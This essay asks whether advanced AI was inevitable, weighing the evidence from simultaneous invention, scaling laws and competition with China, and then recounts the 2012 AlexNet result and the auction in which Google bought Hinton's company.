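# Was advanced AI inevitable? Funding, decisions and competition with China before and after ChatGPT

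## What the question asks, and the background it needs

People disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence was inevitable. The dispute concerns large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the systems that companies have built on them. Some people hold that cheap chips, the text of the internet and commercial rivalry would have produced these systems no matter who ran the laboratories. Others argue that without a small number of investments and decisions, most of them made between 2012 and 2022, the technology would have come later, from other developers or in a different form. Both accounts involve China. In the first, an American company that held back would only have let a Chinese one take its place. In the second, Americans feared a Chinese lead before China had much of one, and that fear helped to start the race.

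The answer matters for policy because people rarely try to control what they think is beyond anyone's control. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, lists the inevitability of AI among the assumptions that shaped them. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the senators he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Yet neither man would consider regulation to slow the technology down, which the study attributes to their belief that no such attempt could work.

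The belief that advanced AI is inevitable may also help to make it so. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) looks at people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Anyone who is sure that AGI will come and will transform society has a strong reason to build it first, and so does every competitor who is equally sure.

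### Four questions in one

An event was inevitable if it would have happened under nearly any realistic course of events. It was contingent if it depended on particular people, decisions or accidents that could realistically have gone otherwise. These definitions leave open what the event is, and "was AI inevitable?" can stand for any of four questions:

- Would anyone ever have built such systems?
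- Would they have appeared about when they did? The measure is the delay: how much later a development would have come if a given decision had gone the other way.
- Would the same people, companies and countries have built them?
- Would they have taken the same form? A lab can open a chatbot to the whole public or keep it for its own staff. It can guard its model or release it as an open-weight model, whose inner numbers anyone can download.

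An example from nuclear physics shows how much the answers can differ. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) recounts the physicist Spencer Weart's research on the four-factor formula, which helps engineers calculate how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. Wartime secrecy kept the research teams apart, yet six of them found the formula independently, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States. A Japanese team came close. If any one team had failed, five others would still have had the formula at about the same time. But the teams wrote it differently and emphasised different factors, and four of the six set it aside as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those two made the bomb. So the formula was close to inevitable, in both substance and date, but how a country used it was not.

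People who argue about inevitability often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered them all. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge, as Fisher and Severini recount, wrote in 1983 that machines would one day take history beyond human understanding. He was less sure how this would happen, and he thought the process unimportant. In *Are Technologies Inevitable*, the economist Matt Clancy concludes that, for technology in general, policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of inventions, but the major paradigms tend to turn up eventually. Even if Clancy is right, that does not mean a company in San Francisco had to release a chatbot in 2022. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to a government that wanted time to prepare, even if it made little difference to the history of civilisation.

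The answer also depends on the starting date. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a draft chapter on the history of technology, Mokyr (2001) complains that historians ask whether the world would have had the light bulb without Edison, but take the knowledge of electricity for granted. Mokyr would rather ask whether anyone would have had the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and thinks probably not. The six nuclear teams, too, worked from the same published physics. Inevitability is much easier to defend from a start in 2012 than from one in 1950, because by 2012 the internet, fast chips and half a century of research on neural networks already existed.

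Distance has a similar effect. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that scholars who study long trends, such as the steady growth in transistors per chip, see patterns that no individual seems able to change. Scholars who study how engineers settled on the shape of the bicycle see rival visions, dead ends and choices. Dafoe complains that the second group dismissed the long trends using methods that could not have detected them. A history of a few companies over fourteen years falls between these two scales and needs both approaches.

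### How the technology works

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, which pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, and these strengths make up nearly all of the network's parameters, or weights. In training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the network has learned useful patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may come to detect faces and objects.

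The approach, called deep learning when the network has many layers, is decades old. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) dates its take-off to the years from 2010 to 2016 and largely credits cheap computation and data. The important change in hardware was the use of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed for video games. A GPU carries out many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training a neural network involves. Misapplied statistical theory had also held the field back by persuading researchers that a large network would merely memorise its examples, so for years they kept to small ones.

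A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all of today's models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network weigh how much the other words in a passage matter for the one it is processing. The transformer also processes all the words of a training passage in parallel, which suits GPUs well. After training a model to predict text, developers train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, to make it work as an assistant.

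Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. For a transformer it comes to roughly six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about a hundred thousand times as much, and a machine that performed a million billion operations a second would need more than three thousand years for it.

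Companies were willing to pay for such growth because its effects were predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. They found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew together. When each compute budget was used as well as possible, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

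These scaling laws are fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems because the slope can change from one setting to another. They also describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody could tell from the curve what a model with a lower loss would be able to do. Still, they bear on inevitability because they suggested that an organisation with enough money could buy the next step, and they were public from January 2020. If each step had needed a rare insight, the loss of one researcher might have stopped progress. Size has counted for less lately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes more of the gains since the start of 2025 to later stages of training and to extra computation while a model works on an answer.

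### From 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two GPUs, and Google bought their new company a few months later. In 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a laboratory in London. A group that included Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The transformer and a Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 both appeared in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer and reached GPT-3 in 2020. Several senior researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. By then Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were training large models in China. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI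 released ChatGPT the next month. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek and Moonshot started up in China. DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, while Chinese labs are some months behind but have the strongest open-weight models.

### How to judge a turning point

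Several moments in that history look like turning points. To judge whether one was, it helps to ask what somebody decided, who else had the means and motive to do the same, how long the delay would have been without that decision, and what part China had in it. Each answer rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing in the past had been different. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, and some historians have dismissed the exercise as a parlour game. The political scientist Jack Levy (2015) thinks it can be more than that if it follows rules, which he sets out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* with examples from war and diplomacy.

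The imagined change should be small. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 is a good starting point because the plot could easily have failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad one because whatever produced it would have changed many other things too. The safest changes to imagine involve options that people seriously considered and narrowly rejected. If leaders passed over an option because they thought its disadvantages outweighed its benefits, a history in which they took it is not a small change. By this standard, we can learn something from imagining a different result in an auction that another bidder nearly won, or an investment that a board almost refused, but very little from imagining a China with a different political system.

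Most arguments that advanced AI was inevitable claim that if one laboratory had not built it, another would have done so soon after. McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, reasoned similarly about the 1965 attack on the US base at Pleiku, which many people blame for the escalation in Vietnam. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another comes along. To estimate how much later AI would have arrived without a given laboratory, one has to know who else had the money, chips and researchers at the time, and whether they wanted to use them for that purpose.

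The substitutes must also fit the imagined world. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure how much railways had contributed to American growth by imagining the country without them, and assumed that cars would have filled the gap. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railways. Imagining history without OpenAI raises a similar difficulty. Its researchers and its investors' money would have gone elsewhere, perhaps to Google, but Google would then have had one fewer rival and perhaps less reason to hurry.

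The lag between two countries' labs is also a poor estimate of how much later a model would have been built if the leader had never existed. This is important when considering China. Matching a rival's model within a year does not show that a lab would have built it alone. The lab knew that such a model was possible, and it may have used distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads abilities without directly extending the best of them.

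Long chains of reasoning deserve little trust, because each uncertain step lowers the chance that the conclusion is right. If a story has five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, it has only about a one-in-three chance of being right. It can therefore be reasonable to claim that some model would have come a year or two later, but not to claim what AI would look like in 2040 if Google had lost an auction in 2012.

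Hindsight makes outcomes seem more inevitable. According to *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff coined the term "creeping determinism" for the way people who know how an uncertain event ended build explanations in which it had to end that way. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had volunteers judge the probability of an outcome three times in each of two scenarios. The volunteers gave higher estimates when they knew the outcome, and their estimates fell when they were then asked to judge as if they did not know it. However, the soccer paper describes a school of thought which holds that warnings do not remove the bias. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also separates the feeling that something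 was bound to happen from the feeling of having known it all along, so someone who was astonished by ChatGPT in 2022 may sincerely think it inevitable now.

Levy reports that people who work through alternative histories become somewhat less prone to the bias. A forecast, budget or rejected proposal written before the outcome is also better evidence than an interview ten years later, particularly in an industry where founders tend to overstate their own importance and executives under criticism tend to say that someone else would have done the same thing. It is just as easy to be overconfident about the alternatives. Levy remarks on scholars who insist that history could have gone differently and then describe with complete confidence how it would have gone. An honest estimate of a delay is therefore usually a range, and sometimes a wide one.

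## The arguments for inevitability and for contingency

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. People who think AI was inevitable still rely on this argument from simultaneous invention. They usually add that computing keeps getting cheaper, and that the rewards of AI are so large that at least one company or country would pursue it.

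Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, combine these points in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that people's choices have little effect on which technologies appear, in what order or in what form. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where a barrier can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. In their view, AI systems that replace workers completely will prove more useful than tools that help them, so somebody will build such systems, and a company can only choose whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

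Sam Altman expressed the same idea in 2019, when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in his newsletter Obsolete that Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist behind the atomic bomb. Miessler (2026) argues in *There Is Only One Technology* that AI became inevitable when someone first tied a chipped stone to a stick. That may be true, but it would be equally true if AI had arrived at any other time or been built by anyone else, so it doesn't help explain what happened in 2022.

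Such views are often called technological determinism, a term that covers two separate claims. The first is that technology follows its own path, and the second is that technology largely decides what kind of society people live in. Only the first bears on whether AI was inevitable. Someone can hold the second without much of the first. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, thinks farming methods go a long way towards explaining how societies govern themselves, since rice needs shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms. But Keller also thinks people can slow a technology down and change how it arrives.

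### Simultaneous invention

Barnett and colleagues use three cases of near-simultaneous invention to argue that the inventions did not depend on any one inventor. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same process for smelting aluminium, so by this argument the world would still have had it if Hall had died young. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone.

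The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, explained why such pairs occur. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers have turned their attention to the problem. Arguments about AI tend to leave out the second condition. By Merton's standard, fast chips and plenty of text did not make large language models inevitable unless enough people were also trying to build them.

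Merton proposed in 1961 that all discoveries, including those made only once, are "in principle multiples", and that the single ones are the cases that need explaining, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Researchers usually drop a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it, so most near-duplicates leave no trace. Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, the book that contains *Convergence*, cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who described abandoning a set of questions because other authors had started on them. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American scientists in 1966, more than 60 per cent said they had been beaten to a result at least once.

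Even Kelly, who believes in inevitability, limits it to general concepts. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly takes this to mean that the electric bulb was inevitable, but no particular design was. The inventor Danny Hillis described invention to him as a funnel in which perhaps 10,000 people think of a possibility, 1,000 see how it might work, 100 settle the details, ten get a device running and one persuades the world to adopt it. Simultaneous invention is therefore most common at the idea stage and least common once ideas become expensive products. Large language models became very expensive to build, so the number of people who thought of building one is a poor guide to the number who could have done it.

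### What the lists leave out

A list of simultaneous inventions includes only things that were invented at least twice. According to *Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics object that the theory of multiple discovery cannot account for discoveries made only once. Discoveries that nobody made are a worse problem for the theory, because no historian can list them.

A little arithmetic shows how many there could be. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts λ successful finders on average over some period, and that the finders work independently. The chance that it has exactly k finders then follows the Poisson distribution:

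P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If λ is 1, about 26 per cent of possible discoveries have two or more finders, enough to fill a long and impressive list. Another 37 per cent have one finder, and the remaining 37 per cent have none. People living at the time would not know about the discoveries that nobody made.

Better evidence comes from counting how often researchers across a whole field duplicate one another. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to do this. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit nearly all their results in one databank before publication. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein searched the databank for teams working on the same protein without knowing it, and found them in 2.9 per cent of cases. Hagstrom's survey suggests a similar rate, about 2.5 per cent per project.

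Patents show how much the choice of sample matters. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes over who invented something first, in which both sides had a working model within a year of each other 70 per cent of the time. But Clancy finds only 1,329 decisions in such disputes, against some 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02 per cent.

If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. On these figures, nobody else can be relied on to produce most papers and patents. A defender of inevitability can fairly reply that most papers and patents matter to nobody, and that important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance that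 somebody else publishes an idea is 10 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy accepts the reply, and concludes that the central advances in knowledge would be made anyway but minor ones might not be, and that the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

The argument from simultaneous invention is stronger for large language models after January 2020, when the scaling laws were published, than before. Anyone who read them could see that a bigger model would predict text better, which made large models look important. Earlier researchers had to take more on faith, and fewer people were trying to build such models.

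### Decades and millennia

Societies with little contact provide another test, because they cannot copy each other. Kelly compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions arose separately in three regions, which were Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia combined with Australia. The order was nearly the same in all three, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues point out that the Spanish and the Aztecs had both arrived at irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracy after more than 10,000 years of separation.

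Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes the example of the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that distant civilisations all made. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Drago rejects the usual explanation, a lack of draught animals, because people can push wheelbarrows and the Incas had llamas. He also cites an astronomical calculating machine that the Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything similarly complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A determinist can answer that wheels and calculating machines did eventually spread. Drago replies that determinism can never be proved wrong if it always allows more time.

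Over shorter periods, the research of separated groups diverges. Clancy reports that when the First World War divided European and American science into two camps, citations of the other side's work fell by 85 per cent, and the topics of papers grew less alike with each year of fighting. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it around 1990 and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

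The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because societies seem to find the same things in much the same order over thousands of years, but often not over ten or twenty. Kelly himself accepts an estimate that without Einstein the world would have waited at least ten years longer for relativity, and treats this as a small exception to inevitability. Ten years is a short time in the history of science, but the same delay would have moved GPT-3 from 2020 to 2030.

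### When rivals share a cause

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, which makes them a favourite example of simultaneous invention. Yet both did so after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. The theory could easily have emerged without Darwin, because Wallace had it too. It is much less clear that it would have emerged as soon without Malthus, although Kelly thinks other naturalists were close.

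The statistics suggest that such links are common. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton plotted 1,546 cases by their number of discoverers and got a Poisson curve, as one would expect if finders were interchangeable and worked independently. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, came to a different result. They searched some 40 million journal articles with a measure called the disruption index:

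D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its sources, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the sources. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 heavily cited papers with high scores and grouped together those that had replaced the same earlier work. For example, papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church form a pair because each recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in a new framework. Some of the groups were far larger than a Poisson distribution would predict.

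Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was right about inevitability and wrong about independence. Their evidence against independence is stronger. They found the same excess of large groups in Merton's list, in Simonton's and in the protein databank, none of which depends on the disruptiveness index. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) warns that a single missing citation can swing that index from −1 to 1, and that the index can hide simultaneous discoveries altogether. The evidence for inevitability is weaker because all the papers in the sample were successes, so it cannot show how many breakthroughs nobody made. Li and colleagues add that funding and infrastructure affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

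Public funding is an example of a shared cause. Drago credits the Apollo programme with giving the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market, and every AI lab since has depended on the industry that grew from it. Merton would not have seen this as an objection, since he thought that scientists far apart made the same discoveries precisely because the same social and intellectual forces acted on all of them. The question then is whether those forces could have been different. One AI lab may be able to replace another, but they all depend on chips, grants and published research that none of them can replace.

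### Cheap computing and large rewards

Falling hardware prices are a reason to expect that any delay would be limited. If the cost of computation halved every two years, to take an illustrative rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. Hundreds of companies and universities could then afford it, and some would presumably try. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the world first had enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later.

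GPT-4 is a single success, though, and as evidence it has the same weakness as an item on a list of inventions. The date of 2020 depended on people's decisions. Nvidia's revenue came from chips that customers, including AI developers, chose to buy. If fewer people had believed in neural networks during the 2010s, Nvidia would have had less reason to develop chips for them, and the necessary computing power might have come later.

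Forecasters have long disagreed about how far to trust hardware trends. Fisher and Severini contrast the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, with the forecaster Theodore Modis, who expects growth to meet natural limits. Modis once fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Computing is known to have become cheaper between 2012 and 2026, so the open question for that period is how much of the fall in price would have happened without demand from AI.

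The argument from reward holds that AI can raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so any country that refuses it will fall behind. Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their original claim. They first say that technologies appear soon after they become possible, but later say this only of technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. He also objects that they judge a technology's importance by when it arrived, so they would have to call unimportant anything that people could have developed but did not. Naming the decisive technologies in advance could avoid this problem, but their essay names AI after it has already arrived.

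The argument is also hard to apply to the past, because a reward can only motivate people who expect it. Drago points out that Google published the transformer when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, that OpenAI's first donors were not looking for a return, and that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. If he is right, some of the most important steps came from people who were not responding to the profits that later seemed to make AI irresistible. The best reply is that profit would have led somebody to take the same steps later, when they were cheaper and the benefits were easier to see. That is plausible, but the dispute is then about how long the delay would have been. Drago thinks these decisions have brought general intelligence decades closer, and cites the fact that experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. But experts would have shortened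 their forecasts whenever progress surprised them, so this doesn't establish what would have happened without OpenAI's donors.

### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues discuss nuclear power and human cloning as possible cases of people successfully refusing an attractive technology. Such cases would be counterexamples to the claim that attractive technologies always arrive on time.

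Nuclear power nearly disappeared in the United States. Barnett and colleagues say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply energy at a similar price. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have no substitute, they say, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop them. Drago replies that substitutes exist partly because people choose to develop them. Wind and solar power were uncompetitive for a long time, and survived because governments and investors paid for them until they could match the cost of fossil fuels.

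The case is a limited test of restraint, because engineers had already invented the reactor and Americans held back only its spread. But by Barnett and colleagues' own reasoning, restraint on AI would have been fairly easy in 2019 and became hard only after ChatGPT had shown what very large language models were worth. A technology company that decided against training one in 2019 gave up little proven profit and had many other AI projects to spend the money on. Its position was closer to that of a power company choosing gas than to that of a government giving up nuclear weapons.

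They concede more in the case of cloning, which they call an apparently genuine counterexample. They reply that cloned people would take decades, if not centuries, to give any country an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This is a reasonable argument about whether human cloning will ever happen. But in making it, they also grant that people have put off a feasible technology for a whole generation, which is longer than the period from 2012 to 2026. Still, cloning doesn't show that people would have waited as long to develop something that brought quick profits.

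Their examples of failed restraint all involve technology that already existed and was easy to copy. Catholic monarchies censored printers but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. These examples are good evidence that a government cannot easily keep a finished invention to itself. They are weaker evidence about whether somebody else would have paid for the first very large language model, because there was not yet a model to copy.

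Barnett and colleagues accept that laws and bans can delay a technology. Keller thinks this concedes most of what matters. The British Empire was going to break up in any case, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A society with more time before advanced AI could prepare for it better. Barnett and colleagues would answer that delay would also harm people, because AI may help to cure diseases, and Keller agrees that slowing down has drawbacks. Both sides here assume that delay is possible and disagree about whether it would be good.

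### Belief as a cause

Ten years after his 1983 prediction of superhuman machines, Vinge added human rivalry to the forces that would produce them. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued that the stakes would be so high that people would stop at nothing to be first. They build on this argument in claiming that a belief in AGI's inevitability can help to bring it about. Lovely describes the same reasoning inside AI companies, where people say that if they hold back, someone less responsible will go ahead.

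A sceptic could answer that companies can compete without believing in inevitability. They race to sell phones and medicines that nobody thinks inevitable, and the hope of profit would have drawn them into AI once there were customers. This explains the years since ChatGPT well, but it works less well for earlier years, when there was little revenue and a belief in AGI was one of the main reasons to spend money on AI. That belief was also well established before 2012, so imagining a history without it means changing much more than one decision.

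Drago points out that Mechanize ends its essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and he asks why anyone would need recruits for something that is bound to happen. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they openly say people can hasten the outcome. But if a few engineers can bring it forward, its date depends on what people decide. Miessler likes the belief in inevitability because it takes guilt and blame out of the discussion. Recruiting engineers and wishing to avoid blame don't make the argument false, but both are reasons to check it carefully.

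### A worked model of delay

A simple model with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose five groups are trying to build something, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success per year. If the chances are independent and spread evenly over time, they add up to a combined rate, and the expected wait for the first success is 1 divided by that rate.

| Groups at work (invented numbers) | Combined rate per year | Expected wait |
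|---|---|---|
| Five groups at 5% | 25% | 4 years |
| Four groups at 5% | 20% | 5 years |
| One group at 20% and four at 5% | 40% | 2.5 years |
| The same without the strong group | 20% | 5 years |

With five equal groups, the loss of one costs a year. If one group is four times as strong as each of the others, its loss doubles the wait from 2.5 years to 5. Both worlds have five competitors, so counting competitors is not enough. (If successes counted only at the end of each year, the four waits would be 4.4, 5.4, 2.9 and 5.4 years.)

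Now suppose that the five equal groups share a cause, such as investors' confidence in the field. Confidence is equally likely to be high, in which case each group succeeds at a rate of 9 per cent a year, or low, in which case the rate is 1 per cent. Each group's average is still 5 per cent, but the expected wait is 2.2 years if confidence is high and 20 years if it is low, which averages about 11 years instead of 4. The chance that all five groups are still without success after ten years rises from 8 per cent to 31 per cent. When confidence is high, losing one group adds only about seven months to the expected wait, while losing confidence adds almost 18 years. Looking only at the number of groups can therefore make the invention seem nearly inevitable when it depends on investors' confidence.

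Removing the strong group may also change the other groups' rates. If its researchers joined the four remaining groups and raised each one's rate from 5 to 8 per cent, the expected wait would be 3.1 years, only about seven months longer than with the strong group. But if investors had backed the four weaker groups mainly because the strong one made the field look promising, and each group's rate fell to 1 per cent without it, the wait would be 25 years. The labs that repeated GPT-3 don't show which case is closer to what happened, because they started out knowing that it had worked.

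## The 2012 auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company and the 2014 sale of DeepMind

For most of the decade before 2012, few researchers expected much from neural networks. The networks had been useful in the 1990s, when American banks read cheques with a system by Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto. But according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun and others got poor results on larger, more complex images. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, writes that people who kept working on neural networks often left the term out of the papers they submitted. The University of Toronto refused for years to hire a second professor to work with Hinton. So few people worked on the problem that Merton's second condition for an inevitable discovery barely held.

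### AlexNet and its Swiss rivals

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph and failed only if all five were wrong. In autumn 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs. The runner-up, which used older methods, failed on 26.2 per cent. AlexNet had trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which sold to gamers for about $500 each, so almost any computer science department could have afforded the equipment.

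Other people had already paid for most of what the students needed, and hardly any of that spending was aimed at general AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began assembling the ImageNet collection in 2007, when most of her field was looking for better algorithms and few people thought more pictures would help. Online workers labelled the images, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them for training. Gamers had paid for the chips' development, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that let researchers run their own programs on them. Canadian public money had funded Hinton's research, partly through a small programme that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started in 2004 to keep neural network researchers in touch.

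A Swiss group had come close to the same result nearly two years earlier. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained similar networks in Lugano on a desktop computer with four gaming cards, two of them GTX 580s (*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, 2011). One network misread 0.35 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 0.40 per cent for the best earlier network of its type. Another achieved a record low error rate of 19.51 per cent on small colour photographs in ten categories. The cards cut training from months to days, which let the group test many designs. Switching to a newer Nvidia card made the program two to three times faster without any new idea about neural networks.

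The group then won a 2011 contest to recognise German traffic signs. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2012) report in *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification* that the group's program got 99.46 per cent of the signs right and was the only one to do better than people. By September 2012 the Swiss networks had won four image contests in a row.

The Swiss researchers had not entered ImageNet. The colour photographs in their tests measured 32 by 32 pixels, and they had 50,000 to train on. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images of 224 by 224 pixels, which came to more than a thousand times as many pixels in total. A network large enough to learn from that much data could also memorise it, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever needed new tricks to prevent that. The engineering was difficult, but others were already using both the method and the hardware. Hinton's group expected that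 faster chips and more data alone would improve its results.

Somebody else would probably have built something like AlexNet soon. But the two groups were not fully independent. The ten-category photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection Krizhevsky had put together in Toronto and named after the Canadian institute, and both groups relied on Nvidia's chips. The Swiss results are good evidence that the field could have managed without AlexNet, but much weaker evidence that it could have done so without Canadian grants or video games. ImageNet may have been the hardest of these to replace. The Swiss networks had beaten people at reading road signs a year before AlexNet and few outsiders had noticed, so it seems to have taken a large, well-known contest to change researchers' minds.

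### Four bidders in a casino hotel

Days after the AlexNet paper appeared, Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, China's largest search company, emailed Hinton. Yu had studied in Nanjing and Munich, worked in Silicon Valley, and met Hinton at a workshop in Canada. He put Hinton in touch with a Baidu vice president, who offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. According to Metz, the two sides were close to a deal when Hinton asked if he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed.

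Hinton reasoned that large companies would pay far more to buy a business than to hire three academics, so he founded DNNresearch, which had three members, no products and no plans to make any. He held the auction in December 2012 at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an almost unknown two-year-old start-up. They submitted bids by email. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million, or the auction ended.

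DeepMind offered shares because it could not match the other bidders' cash, and it dropped out early. Microsoft left, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding up to $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each member of the company. Hinton suspended the bidding for the night. The next day he announced that the auction was over and sold to Google, whose negotiators thought he was joking because the price was still rising. Hinton cared more about where he and his students would work than about a few million more, and he later admitted that he had wanted Google to win all along.

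Baidu's bid shows that at least one large Chinese company took deep learning as seriously as any American company did, almost five years before China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI. An executive in Beijing took over from Yu when the price reached $24 million, which shows that the interest extended to the top of the firm. But Baidu was only one company, persuaded by one well-connected researcher, and it wanted the technology for the same purposes as Google, such as better search and speech recognition. Nothing in Metz's account suggests that the Chinese state was involved in the bid.

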